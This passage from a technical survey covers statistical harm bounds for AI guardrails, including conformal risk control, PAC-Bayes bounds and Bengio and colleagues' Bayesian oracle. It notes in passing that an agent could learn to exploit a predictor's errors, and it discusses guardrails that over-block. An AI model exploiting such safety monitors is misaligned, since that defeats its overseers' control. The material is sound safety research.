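*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) uses conformal risk control to decide when a language model should hand a decision to a more cautious one. A Primary model scores each possible answer. If the top score beats every other by more than a margin λ, the system gives that answer. Otherwise a Guardian, which may be another model or a person, chooses among the answers within the margin. The loss is the gap in quality, as judged by the Guardian, between the best of all the answers and the best answer within the margin. A larger λ leaves the Guardian more answers to choose from, so the loss falls as λ rises.

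In one experiment, the aim was to save money without losing much accuracy. The Primary was GPT-4.1 nano, the Guardian was the larger GPT-4.1, and the task was 684 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Each of 30 trials used 400 questions for calibration and 284 for testing. Alone, the Primary answered 55.9% of questions correctly and the Guardian 83.3%. With α = 0.10, which allows accuracy to be at most ten percentage points below the Guardian's, the system reached 76.6%. It consulted the Guardian on 62% of questions and cost about a third less than using the Guardian every time. Choosing between the models at random, at the same cost, was about three percentage points less accurate.

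Overman and Bayati also tested the method on harmful content, using 3,552 prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset for which the more helpful of two answers was the less safe one. The Guardian was a fixed rule that picked the answer with the lower severity label. Over 30 random splits, with 500 prompts each for calibration and testing, the average loss stayed within every budget tested, from 0.10 to 0.60.

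These bounds are relative to the Guardian. If the Guardian misjudges an answer, the loss is wrong too, and calibration cannot detect the error. On the harmful content, the rule used existing severity labels, but a deployed system would need a person or a model to supply them. The guarantee also averages over calibration sets, so it corresponds to the laboratory's 0.35%, not its 0.59%.

*MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) handles several filters. Each filter has its own score and threshold, and the first score to exceed its threshold determines the response, such as a refusal. The algorithm sets the thresholds one after another and tightens each budget slightly to allow for the thresholds already chosen. It keeps every constraint within its budget in expectation.

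Their experiment used answers from a small language model, Alpaca-7B, to prompts from the same PKU-SafeRLHF collection. A safety classifier supplied two harmfulness scores, one for violent crime, indiscriminate weapons and self-harm, and the other for non-violent crime, defamation and privacy. A third score measured how uncertain the model was about its own text. Averaged over ten splits, each with 500 calibration prompts and 500 test prompts, all three quantities stayed close to their budgets. The objective, the unhelpfulness of the answers that passed, was lower than with Learn Then Test.

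Each of the three controlled "risks" measures how often a filter blocks an answer, weighted by how unhelpful the refusal is. The guarantee therefore limits unhelpful refusals, but not the harm that passes through the guardrail. The objective doesn't measure that harm either, since it counts only unhelpfulness. A safety argument would need a constraint on the harm itself, with unhelpful refusals counted in the objective.

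### When a stricter guardrail can do worse

Some natural measures of harm, such as the share of allowed steps that cause harm, can rise as the guardrail tightens. Suppose a lenient setting allows 1,000 steps, of which five are harmful, and a stricter one allows 500, of which four are harmful. The stricter guardrail allows fewer harmful steps, but their share rises from 0.5% to 0.8%. A stricter guardrail can also cause an accident by blocking a step that would have cooled an overheating flask. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) addresses the same problem when the setting controls an agent's choice of actions.

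With non-monotone losses, conformal risk control can miss its target by almost any amount, as *Conformal Risk Control* proves with an example. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, show how the failure depends on the number of settings. In the example, every setting except the last is unsafe, and the losses at different settings are independent. With 99 calibration cases, a target of 10%, and a true rate of 20% at each unsafe setting, their formula gives any one unsafe setting about a 0.27% chance of looking safe. With ten unsafe settings, the method rarely selects one of them. With 1,000, it selects an unsafe one about 93% of the time, and the expected loss is nearly 19%.

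The 2022 paper suggests replacing each loss with the worst loss at that setting or any stricter one, so that the loss never rises as the setting gets stricter. This is valid but can be very conservative. If blocking everything would cause an accident in 1% of cases, the adjusted rate never drops below 1%.

Two papers from 2026 avoid the adjustment. Aldirawi and colleagues keep the original rule and calculate how far it can overshoot on a finite list of m settings:

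excess ≤ B √(ln(2m) / 2n) + B / (2√(2n ln(2m)))

They assume independent cases, a bounded loss, and a last setting whose average loss is within the target. The user subtracts the excess from α before calibrating. At a target of 20%, with m = 100 settings and n = 10,000 cases, the excess is 1.8 percentage points, which many users could accept. For the laboratory's 2,000 steps, it is about 4 points, more than ten times the 0.35% target. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take about three million steps. Aldirawi and colleagues prove that the excess's dependence on m and n cannot be improved in general for this rule, but they give tighter corrections for losses that vary little, such as those from rare harms.

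Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, uses stability, which is how much the average loss changes when one case is added to or removed from the calibration set. If the change is at most β, calibrating at α − β keeps the expected loss below α. Losses that fall steadily have β = 0, so the method reduces to the original one. He also derives β for the share of accepted predictions that are wrong, which corresponds to the share of allowed steps that are harmful. This β depends on how many places the threshold moves in the ranking of cases when one case is left out. For 2,000 steps and a small α, each place adds about 0.1 percentage points to β. He proposes estimating the average number of places by resampling the data, but anyone using this estimate in a safety argument would have to defend it as an extra assumption.

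For a very low harm rate, Learn Then Test looks like the better choice. It doesn't require a steadily falling loss, its guarantee holds with a stated confidence, and its binomial p-values give tighter bounds when harm is rare. In the laboratory it certified a rate of 0.95% across 100 arbitrary settings, whereas the general correction of Aldirawi and colleagues would add about 4 percentage points to the 0.35%.

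### PAC-Bayes bounds

The methods so far choose from a list of settings for a finished predictor. PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, cover a whole distribution over predictors or policies. The user chooses a distribution P, called the prior, before seeing the data, and may then use the data to choose any other distribution Q, called the posterior. The bound applies to a randomised guardrail that draws a fresh predictor from Q for every step. Let R(Q) be its true harm rate and R̂(Q) its average harm rate on the n logged steps. A standard form states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once,

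R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n / δ)) / 2n)

The first term is the observed rate, which falls as Q concentrates on predictors that do well on the log. That concentration also loosens the bound by increasing KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the data have moved Q from P and is zero if Q has not moved. If P spreads its weight evenly over 100 guardrails and Q puts all its weight on one, the divergence is ln 100, or 4.6. The logarithm containing δ grows slowly with the confidence level, and moving from 95% to 99.9% confidence adds only 3.9 to the numerator. Both terms are divided by 2n, so their contribution shrinks as the log grows.

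With six harms in 2,000 steps and Q equal to P, this form gives 4.6%, because it is loose for rare events, like the simple Hoeffding bound. A sharper version bounds kl(R̂(Q)‖R(Q)) instead of the difference between the two rates, where kl(a‖b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)). The upper limit is (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n / δ)) / n. This version gives about 1.05% when Q equals P and about 1.35% when Q puts all its weight on one guardrail out of 100. Bonferroni's correction gave 0.95% for the same choice, so PAC-Bayes is looser for a short list of guardrails.

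Its advantage is that it handles families too large to list, such as all the possible weights of a neural network. It also needs no separate calibration set, because the bound holds even when the same data are used to choose Q. But the divergence for a large network can easily be as large as the number of logged steps. With a divergence of 2,000 and 2,000 steps, even the sharper version only limits the harm rate to 64%, which is useless. For a large predictor that is already trained, holding back 2,000 steps and using the binomial limit will usually give a far tighter bound.

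A laboratory would probably combine its predictors instead of drawing one at random for each step. If the predictors vote with weights given by Q, a harmful step passes only when predictors with at least half the weight allow it. The voting guardrail's harm rate is then at most twice R(Q), so 1.05% becomes 2.1%.

P is called a prior, but unlike a Bayesian prior it does not have to express anyone's beliefs. A badly chosen P, such as one that gives almost no weight to good predictors, leads to a large divergence and a loose bound, but the bound still holds. The Bayesian harm bounds of Bengio and colleagues place a stronger requirement on the prior, because their proofs rely on the true theory starting with some weight and keeping enough of it as the data come in.

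## What does a Bayesian predictor's own harm bound guarantee?

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., peer-reviewed version 2025) bounds the probability that a particular action causes harm in the agent's present situation. It derives this bound from a prior and a stream of observations, without a calibration set. This is the bound a guardrail requires, and the conformal and PAC methods described so far do not provide it. But it relies on assumptions about the prior and the computation that nobody can confirm from a log of past steps.

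### The most pessimistic plausible theory

Bengio and colleagues use "theory" to mean a complete world model that gives a probability to every possible sequence of observations and, for each situation and action, a probability of harm. The predictor holds a possibly infinite list of theories, with a prior weight for each. After every observation, it multiplies each theory's weight by the probability the theory gave to that observation, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. One theory on the list, the true theory, generates the data, but nobody knows which one.

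The bound is the highest probability of harm under any theory that is still plausible. Which theories count as plausible depends on whether the observations are independent.

If they are, the predictor multiplies each theory's posterior weight by its harm probability and picks the theory with the largest product. In the earlier example, the theory that the reagent is pure had weight 0.9 and a harm probability of 1%, and the theory that it contains traces of metal had weight 0.1 and a harm probability of 31%. The products are 0.009 and 0.031, so the predictor picks the second theory, and the bound is that theory's harm probability, 31%.

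Bengio and colleagues prove that if the true theory has a prior weight above zero, this bound never underestimates the true harm probability once there is enough independent data. By then, the true theory's weight exceeds every other theory's. If the rule picks another theory, that theory has a smaller weight but at least as large a product of weight and harm probability, so its harm probability must be higher than the true theory's.

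The theorem does not specify when that point arrives. If the metal theory is true but its weight is only 0.02, the products are 0.0098 for the pure theory and 0.0062 for the metal theory, so the rule returns a bound of 1%. The wait depends on how much the theories' predictions differ. On average, each observation raises the logarithm of the ratio of the true theory's weight to a rival's by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions. If the metal theory were true and the laboratory kept repeating this step, overcoming a nine-to-one disadvantage would take about three repetitions. It would take about 560 if the true harm probability were 2% and the rival theory's were 1%, and about 57,000 if they were 2 in 10,000 and 1 in 10,000.

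### Why the true theory keeps some weight

An agent in a laboratory chooses each step after seeing the results of the last, so its observations are not independent. Bengio and colleagues therefore prove a second result, which allows any dependence between observations and holds from the first one. The proof relies on a fact about the inverse of the true theory's weight.

Suppose the metal theory is true and has weight 0.1, so its inverse weight is 10. The laboratory carries out the step once. If harm occurs, which has a 31% chance, the theory's weight rises to 0.775 and the inverse falls to 1.29. If no harm occurs, which has a 69% chance, the weight falls to 0.072 and the inverse rises to 13.9. The expected inverse is 0.31 × 1.29 + 0.69 × 13.9, which is still 10.

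This is not a coincidence. Let w* be the true theory's current weight, wⱼ the weight of theory j, and P*(z) and Pⱼ(z) the probabilities that the true theory and theory j give to the next observation z. By Bayes' rule, the new inverse weight after observing z is Σⱼ wⱼPⱼ(z) / (w*P*(z)). Its expected value is

Σ_z P*(z) × Σⱼ wⱼPⱼ(z) / (w*P*(z)) ≤ (1/w*) × Σⱼ wⱼ Σ_z Pⱼ(z) = 1/w*

The factor P*(z) cancels. Each theory's probabilities add up to 1, and so do the weights, which leaves 1/w*. The result is an inequality because the left-hand side includes only observations that have positive probability under the true theory.

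A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at M has a probability of at most M/c of ever reaching c. For example, a gambler who starts with £100, plays only fair games and cannot borrow has at most a 5% chance of ever holding £2,000.

The inverse of the true theory's posterior weight starts at 1/prior, where "prior" is its prior weight. By Ville's inequality, the probability that this inverse ever reaches 1/(δ × prior) is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior weight never falls below δ times its prior weight, however long the agent runs. With a prior weight of 1% and δ = 5%, this lower bound is 0.0005.

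In general, this floor can't be raised by much. Bengio and colleagues construct a case with two theories that disagree only about the first observation. The true theory gives it probability δ, and the rival gives it probability 1. If δ is 5%, the true theory starts with a weight of 1%, and the observation occurs, its weight drops to 0.000505. It then stays there because the two theories agree about every later observation.

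### Choosing the cut-off

The predictor turns this floor into a harm bound by ranking the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if the theory's weight is at least a fraction κ of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The combined weight is never more than 1, so any theory with a weight of at least κ stays in. If κ is below δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always in the set, and

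P(harm | true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm) given by any theory in the set

for every situation, every action and every moment at once. In the example, κ must be below 0.0005. The owners can also accumulate data and check the bound as often as they like without using up any of the 5%.

A cruder version of the bound doesn't need the set. It divides the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability by δ times the true theory's prior weight. With the same figures, this multiplies the metal theory's product of 0.031 by 2,000. The resulting bound of 62 is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

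A small κ makes the guardrail cautious. Suppose the pure theory has weight 0.9, the metal theory has 0.0992, and a third theory has 0.0008. The third theory is that the flask has a hidden crack and will burst with 90% probability. The average harm probability is about 4%. But the crack theory's weight is above the cut-off of 0.0005, so the bound is 90% and the guardrail blocks the step. It will probably keep blocking the step, because the laboratory can't gather evidence against the crack theory from a step it never carries out.

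The owners also have to choose κ using the prior weight of a theory that they can't identify. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (Kirschner, Krause and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a set that contains every theory whose posterior weight is at least δ times its own prior weight. The same argument from Ville's inequality shows that the true theory stays in this set with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever its prior weight was. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020) uses the same ratio of prior to posterior. *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes* (2020) applies it to Gaussian processes, a common Bayesian model of unknown functions, where a prior that fits the true function badly makes the confidence set wider but leaves it valid.

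However, this version can be even more cautious. A theory with a prior weight of one in a billion stays in the set until the data count against it. If it predicts an explosion the first time a flask passes 81 °C, no amount of data from cooler flasks will remove it. A fixed κ of 0.0005 would normally exclude a theory that improbable.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chose among ten options, called arms, and learned from the rewards. Each arm had ten yes-or-no features that the agent could see. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined which features added to the reward. An arm's average reward was the number of those features it had, and individual rewards varied around that average with a standard deviation of 1.

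The bandit exploded if a payout exceeded a fixed limit, so the best-paying arms were the most dangerous. This imitates a conflict between profit and safety. The agent favoured arms that it expected to pay well, and a guardrail blocked any arm whose harm estimate exceeded a threshold C. Episodes lasted at most 25 steps and ended early if the bandit exploded or the guardrail blocked all ten arms.

There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, each a theory with the same prior weight, so the predictor could calculate the posterior exactly. The experiment compared guardrails that used the Bayesian bounds with one that used the posterior average and one that "cheated" by using the true theory. Each result is an average over 10,000 episodes.

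With κ close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward, even when C was fairly high. With κ close to 1, it rarely blocked an arm and explosions were frequent. For values in between, it performed much like the posterior average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, and sometimes the reverse. The rule for independent data, whose assumptions did not hold here, was about as cautious as the guardrail with small κ.

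Even the cheating guardrail allowed many explosions when C was 0.1. An agent that takes a 10% risk at each of 25 steps has about a 93% chance of an explosion, so the limit on each action's risk has to be much lower than the risk the owners would accept for a whole run.

In a separate test, the agent chose arms at random, with no guardrail and no explosions, and the experimenters compared the bound with the true harm probability. To guarantee 95% confidence with 1,024 equally weighted theories, κ would have to be below about 0.00005, and above about 0.001 the theorem guarantees nothing. In the test, the bound was at least as high as the true harm probability much more often than the theorem required. But for dangerous arms with a true harm probability of 50%, large values of κ usually gave a bound below 50%. The good overall result came from safer arms, whose harm probability is easy to overestimate.

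An owner who raised κ to make the guardrail more useful, and checked only how often the bound held on average, could therefore miss the failures that matter most. The experiment also used a small problem with exact inference, so it did not test a neural network's approximation of the posterior.

### What the theorem assumes

The bound requires the true theory to be on the list. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a predictor that considers only two theories, that the coin lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time. The posterior never stops swinging between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other. In the laboratory, if no theory on the list allows for metal traces, even the most pessimistic theory may give a harm probability that is too low.

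One response is to make the list of theories enormous. In his February 2024 essay *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio suggests representing theories as computer programs of any length, with a prior that halves for each extra bit. Such a list should include the correct theory, or at least the best one a human could conceive.

But this makes the true theory's prior weight tiny. If the true program is 100 bits long, its prior weight is at most about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and κ must be below about 4 × 10⁻³². Suppose the true theory now has a posterior weight of 0.9. Any program up to about 100 bits longer that agrees with all the data so far would still be in the plausible set. The set could include a copy of the true theory with an added exception that the next step causes an explosion, if the exception can be written in 100 bits. A guardrail that accounted for every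 such program would block everything. A longer list makes it safer to assume that the truth is on it, but makes the bound less useful.

Bengio and colleagues list over-caution as an open problem because some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. They suggest that a mentor could help by showing the agent safe behaviour.

The theorem also assumes that someone can find the most pessimistic theory in the set. The guardrail must search a vast number of theories for each proposed action, and failing to find a dangerous one doesn't prove that none exists. Bengio and colleagues say that approximating the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone. They suggest training a network to propose theories assuming that the action caused harm. A stronger alternative is a mathematical certificate that no plausible theory gives a harm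 probability above the limit.

A full theory of a laboratory may also be too large to write down. Bengio and colleagues want bounds that need only partial explanations, such as an account of what one contaminant does in one flask, but they leave such bounds to future work.

### Errors in the learned posterior

The theorem uses the exact posterior, while a learned Bayesian predictor only approximates it. In the essay, Bengio distinguishes three kinds of error. The network may give slightly wrong weights to the right theories, which more training can reduce. It may give weight to theories that the data rule out, which usually makes the guardrail too cautious. The dangerous error is giving too little weight to a theory that deserves a lot. If the network gives almost no weight to the theory about metal traces, the bound falls from 31% to 1%.

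Missing theories are also hard to detect. A network can check its own proposals against the data, but it will almost never propose a theory that it gives almost no weight. Bengio suggests sampling from a second, more exploratory model and making sure that the network considers every theory in the scientific literature. The network might then miss only theories that humans have also missed.

Kirschner and colleagues offer a partial remedy for inaccurate weights. Before each observation, an approximate predictor assigns a probability to every possible outcome. The user later multiplies together the probabilities assigned to the outcomes that occurred. A theory stays in the set if the probability it assigned to the same sequence of outcomes is at least δ times that product. The proof again uses Ville's inequality and holds however poor the approximation is, provided each prediction came before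 its outcome.

Suppose the predictor's probabilities multiply to 0.001 and δ is 5%. Any theory that gave the sequence a probability of at least 0.00005 stays in the set. For a worse predictor, whose product is 0.0001, the threshold drops to 0.000005, so more theories stay and the harm bound becomes more cautious. Errors in the predictor therefore make the bound less useful, but the guarantee still holds. In its basic form, the method assumes that the true theory is among the candidates, and someone still has to search them, so it cannot recover the metal theory if nobody considers it.

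Errors that are rare on ordinary steps could also become common on the steps an agent proposes, if the agent has learned to exploit them.

### The 2026 argument for an honest predictor

In the July 2026 version of *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues use a guardrail based on the predictor's estimate of the posterior probability of harm, rather than searching for a pessimistic theory. This probability averages over theories and would be 4% in the reagent example. Their theorem concerns the risk that training produces a predictor that helps to bring about serious harm by repeatedly calling dangerous outputs safe.

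They group all the predictors that training could produce into bands according to their training loss, which measures how far a predictor's answers are from the posterior. A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of harm by more than a set amount, compared with never giving an answer. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the network's weights are random. Let C be the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. The theorem says that at every stage of training

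P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

The theorem follows in a few lines from these definitions, so the safety argument depends on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small for harms that require many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users. This would require the guardrail to misjudge 100 important messages to each user. If each misjudgement had an independent 1% chance, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this as an illustration, since real errors would not be independent.

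They expect C to be modest because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of deploying it, so nothing directly pushes training towards dangerous predictors. But nobody can compute R or C directly. Researchers could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses, but failing to find them would not confirm it.

The theorem defines "dangerous" by the probability of harm under the Bayesian posterior, so it does not cover cases where the posterior itself is wrong. If the exact posterior puts the risk of a flask bursting at 1%, a predictor that also gives 1% counts as safe, even if the true risk is 31%. A single such mistake can lead to a burst flask without any coordination, so the argument that dangerous predictors are rare does little to protect a laboratory from ordinary accidents.

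The argument also assumes that a guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe over a whole run. Limiting the risk at each step does not guarantee this, because small risks accumulate. Bengio and colleagues note that a real deployment would have to divide its total risk budget among the steps.

They propose a safety margin to account for approximation error. If the predictor's estimate is within one percentage point of the posterior, an owner can keep the posterior harm probability of each allowed step below 4% by blocking every step with an estimate of 3% or more. They leave quantifying the error to future work. Their accuracy argument assumes that the predictor converges to the posterior on most deployment queries, so the predictor may remain overconfident on rare ones.

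### What a calibrated threshold adds and gives up

A wrapper counts every harm that gets past the guardrail, whatever made the predictor miss it. Suppose some bottles of reagent in the 2,000-step trial contained metal, and none of the predictor's theories covered metal. If six harms got through, including some from those bottles, all six count toward the upper limit of 0.59% on the harm rate at 95% confidence.

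If its assumptions hold, the Bayesian bound limits the risk of each step separately, while the 0.59% is an average over all proposed steps. The binomial limit also assumes that the owners fixed the trial's size in advance and analyzed the results once. If they recalculated it after every step and stopped as soon as it looked low enough, the chance that the limit was too low would be higher than 5%. They can check the Bayesian bound at any time, because Ville's inequality covers the entire run.

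A wrapper also needs the predictor to stay fixed. A Bayesian predictor normally updates its weights after every step, so a threshold calibrated on its March scores might be wrong for its June scores. The owners could freeze the predictor between calibrations, but then it wouldn't learn from new accidents until the next calibration.

Calibration seems compatible with the 2026 training rules if it only sets the guardrail's threshold, because Bengio and colleagues allow the code around the predictor to make safety decisions using explicit, audited criteria. But their rules forbid selecting a predictor by the consequences of deploying it, which rules out using the trial's accident figures to choose between trained predictors.

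### Using the Bayesian model to supply the score

The owners can combine the two approaches. The most pessimistic plausible theory's harm probability is between 0 and 1, so they can use it as the harm score and calibrate on top of it. The cut-off κ then becomes an ordinary setting. The owners could pair ten values of κ with ten harm thresholds and test all 100 combinations with Learn Then Test. A combination that lets through six harms in 2,000 steps would have a certified harm rate of about 0.95%, even if κ is far above the 0.0005 that the theorem requires. The owners would lose the guarantee for each individual step, but the pessimistic score might still separate dangerous steps from safe ones better than an average does.

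The split conformal method that Angelopoulos and Bates describe for Bayesian models uses the posterior probability of an outcome as the score and has to set some data aside for calibration. *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021) avoids this by making full conformal prediction computationally practical for Bayesian models. Its method takes a sample of parameter values from the existing posterior and gives more weight to those that make a candidate outcome more likely. This approximates the posterior that would result from adding the candidate to the data, so the predictor doesn't have to be retrained for every candidate. The method needs only that sample, and it is valid up to the random error of the sampling. It also extends to data that fall into groups, such as steps from several laboratories.

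*Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (Snell and Griffiths, 2025) derives conformal methods from a Bayesian argument. Bayesian quadrature estimates the area under a curve from a few points, using a prior over possible curves. Here the curve gives the losses in order from smallest to largest, and the area under it is the expected loss.

Suppose the laboratory sorts its 2,000 losses. It knows these losses but not what share of future losses would fall between one and the next. If the steps are independent, the 2,001 shares behave like the pieces of a stick broken at 2,000 random places, whatever the distribution of losses. To be cautious, Snell and Griffiths assign each piece the higher of the two losses at its ends. The last piece, above the worst observed loss, gets the largest possible loss, B. Multiplying each piece's length by its loss and adding the results gives a random total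 whose distribution bounds the expected loss.

When each loss is 0 or 1 and six harms got through, seven of the 2,001 pieces have a loss of 1. Their combined length has a mean of 7/2,001, or 0.35%, the figure from conformal risk control, and a 95th percentile of 0.59%, the binomial limit. Snell and Griffiths therefore obtain conformal risk control as the average of a distribution. They argue that users should look at the whole distribution because an average can hide a substantial chance of a much higher loss.

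The method also works for graded losses, where the binomial limit doesn't apply. If each of the six accidents released a tenth of the flask's contents, the mean is about 0.08% of the contents per step and the 95th percentile is about 0.18%. Most of the mean comes from the last piece, which allows for a total release, though none has been observed yet.

Snell and Griffiths describe their bound as valid for every prior, but this is true only of priors over the shape of the curve between the observed losses. The lengths of the pieces keep the same distribution whatever the losses turn out to be. An owner who was certain from the start that the guardrail's harm rate was 2% would still believe this after seeing six harms in 2,000 steps, so the 0.59% limit would not describe that owner's beliefs. The limit itself does not depend on anyone's beliefs, because the binomial calculation gives the same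 number without a prior.

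## Can the harm probability of one particular action be bounded?

The Bayesian bound of Bengio and colleagues applies to one particular action, but it assumes a prior that includes the true theory. Calibration needs no prior, but it guarantees only averages over many steps. When situations never repeat exactly, any method that is valid for individual steps in every possible laboratory must almost always give useless bounds. A lab owner who wants a claim about a single flask has to repeat the same step many times, accept an average over similar steps, or assume something about the chemistry.

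### Two laboratories with the same log

Suppose the owners want conformal prediction with a conditional guarantee, meaning that in every possible laboratory, the prediction set must contain the true outcome at least 95% of the time for the exact situation and action at hand. The guardrail allows an action only if the prediction set for it excludes "harm".

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved that for at least 95% of the calibration sets the laboratory might draw, such a guardrail would block practically every step, even perfectly safe ones. His result applies to situations that have no chance of recurring exactly, as when temperatures and volumes vary continuously.

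To see why, suppose that steps near 60 °C are safe and that the procedure leaves "harm" out of their sets 10% of the time. Some slice of temperatures around 60 °C is so narrow that only one proposed step in a million falls inside it. A log of 2,000 steps has a 0.2% chance of containing any step from the slice. A second laboratory could be identical except that every step in the slice bursts the flask. The two laboratories would produce the same log 99.8% of the time, so in the second laboratory the procedure would leave out "harm" for steps in the slice at least 9.8% of the time, which exceeds the 5% allowed under the guarantee. A procedure that is valid in both laboratories can therefore leave out "harm" at most 5.2% of the time in the first one, and a narrower slice brings this limit down toward 5%.

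The same argument applies to forecasts of a number, such as the highest temperature a flask will reach. Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, proved that a procedure with a conditional guarantee must return infinitely long ranges. Vovk notes that his 5% cannot be improved, because a procedure that returns every outcome 95% of the time and nothing otherwise satisfies the conditional guarantee. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* derives the impossibility by treating a conditional guarantee as an average guarantee that must hold whichever situation comes next.

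A distribution-free guarantee has to hold even for a flask that is safe at one temperature and certain to burst a ten-thousandth of a degree higher. It is reasonable to believe that no real flask behaves this way, but that is an assumption about chemistry.

### Protecting every large group

The owners might ask for less, such as 95% coverage within every group of situations that makes up at least 1% of proposed steps. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, point out that a strict enough average guarantee provides this. If the procedure errs on at most 0.05% of all steps, it errs on at most 5% of any group that makes up at least 1% of them, even if every error falls in that group.

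They then proved that no method can produce prediction ranges that are substantially shorter on average. The requirement applies to every possible group of situations, so a method has to allow for a group that contains nearly all of its errors. For the laboratory's temperature forecasts, 99.95% coverage from 2,000 logged steps requires a margin as wide as the largest error in the log.

### An interval for the harm probability

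Prediction sets give only coarse information about yes-or-no outcomes. If a step has a 30% chance of causing harm, neither answer alone is right 95% of the time, so a 95% prediction set usually has to contain both. The owners would learn more from an interval for the harm probability itself, such as "between 0 and 0.3%".

Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, studied how short such an interval can be. Let α be the share of steps on which the interval may fail. She requires that in every possible laboratory

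P(the interval contains P(harm | s, a)) ≥ 1 − α

where the outer probability averages over steps and calibration sets. This is far weaker than being right about each step. Even so, if situations never repeat, the interval must also contain the outcome, written as 1 for harm and 0 for no harm, at least 1 − α of the time.

Her proof can be illustrated with two laboratories. In laboratory A, every step has a harm probability of 0.001. Laboratory B has a fixed list of a billion situations, drawn at random from those that occur in A, and every step in B is a random pick from this list. The outcome of each situation on the list was fixed in advance by rolling a thousand-sided die. If the die landed on one particular face, the flask is certain to burst in that situation, and otherwise it is certain not to.

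There is about a 0.2% chance that the 2,000 logged steps and the new one include the same situation twice. If no situation repeats, each logged step in either laboratory has a one-in-a-thousand chance of showing harm, so nobody could tell from the log which laboratory produced it. The procedure therefore returns intervals with the same distribution in both. In B, the harm probability of a step is always 0 or 1 and equals its outcome, so an interval that contains the harm probability also contains the outcome. In A, the interval must therefore contain the outcome as often as it contains the harm probability in B, to within 0.2 percentage points. A longer list of situations makes that gap arbitrarily small.

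### What this means for a harm rate of one in a thousand

Suppose every step has a true harm probability of 0.001, as in laboratory A, and the owners allow the interval to miss the outcome on one step in 10,000. The outcome is 1 when a step causes harm, so the interval should contain 1 on those steps. The procedure can't predict which steps they will be, so if a share x of the intervals leave out 1, the intervals miss the outcome on at least 0.001 × x of all steps. Keeping that at or below 0.0001 requires x to be at most 10%, so the upper end of the interval must be 1 on at least 90% of steps.

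A third laboratory, C, shows how long the interval must be. In C, 99.8% of the situations on the list have a harm probability of 0, and each of the others has its own harm probability, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The average is again 0.001, so C's log also looks like A's. To fail on at most 0.01% of steps, the procedure can miss at most 5% of the situations in the risky 0.2%. Because their harm probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its interval must have a mean length of at least 0.95.

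For a constant harm probability t of at most one half, Barber's general formula for the smallest possible mean length is

1 − α/(2t) if α is below t, and t/(2α) if α is at least t but below one half

If harm probabilities vary from step to step but always lie between t and 1 − t, the mean length is at least this large. The table applies the formula to a harm probability of 0.001.

| Share of steps on which the interval may fail | How often its upper end must be 1 | Smallest possible mean length |
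|---|---|---|
| 5% | no minimum | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | no minimum | 0.50 |
| 0.05% | at least 50% of the time | 0.75 |
| 0.01% | at least 90% of the time | 0.95 |

The formula does not include the number of logged steps, so two billion steps would help no more than 2,000. Barber also constructs a procedure whose intervals approach these lengths as the predictor improves and the dataset grows, so the limits are nearly achievable.

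The interval in the 5% row is short because a 5% tolerance is fifty times the average harm probability of 0.001, so the procedure can miss every harm and still keep its guarantee. With that average, at most 5% of steps can have a harm probability above 0.02, because otherwise the average would be higher. An owner who knows the average can therefore give every step the interval from 0 to 0.02 and be right at least 95% of the time in any laboratory with that average. Drawing the upper end at random between 0 and 0.02 also works, and halves the mean length to 0.01. But in laboratory B, where one step in a thousand is certain to burst the flask, each of those steps gets an upper limit of at most 0.02.

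The owners can apply the same averaging argument to the 2,000-step trial without further assumptions. With 95% confidence, the trial limits the rate of steps that are both allowed and harmful to 0.59%, so at most 1.2% of proposed steps are ones that the guardrail allows and that have a harm probability above 50%. Ten flasks in every thousand could still have an even chance of bursting.

The Bayesian bound can do better because a prior can give very little weight to laboratories like B. However, a prior over every possible computer program reintroduces such exceptions.

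### When the same situation comes up again

Barber's proof depends on situations never repeating. With enough repeats in a log, one could tell the two laboratories apart, because two steps in the same situation always have the same outcome in laboratory B but may have different outcomes in A.

The laboratory can create repeats on purpose. Vovk points out that if a situation has a real chance of recurring, a procedure can calibrate on that situation alone. If the robots carry out one step 2,995 times behind the blast shield without harm, the binomial upper limit on its harm probability is 0.1% at 95% confidence. This bounds the risk of a single action without a prior, but only if the next flask matches the others in everything that affects the risk. A new drum of solvent, for example, might contain traces of metal. Few owners would repeat a step that often unless they planned to use it thousands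 of times.

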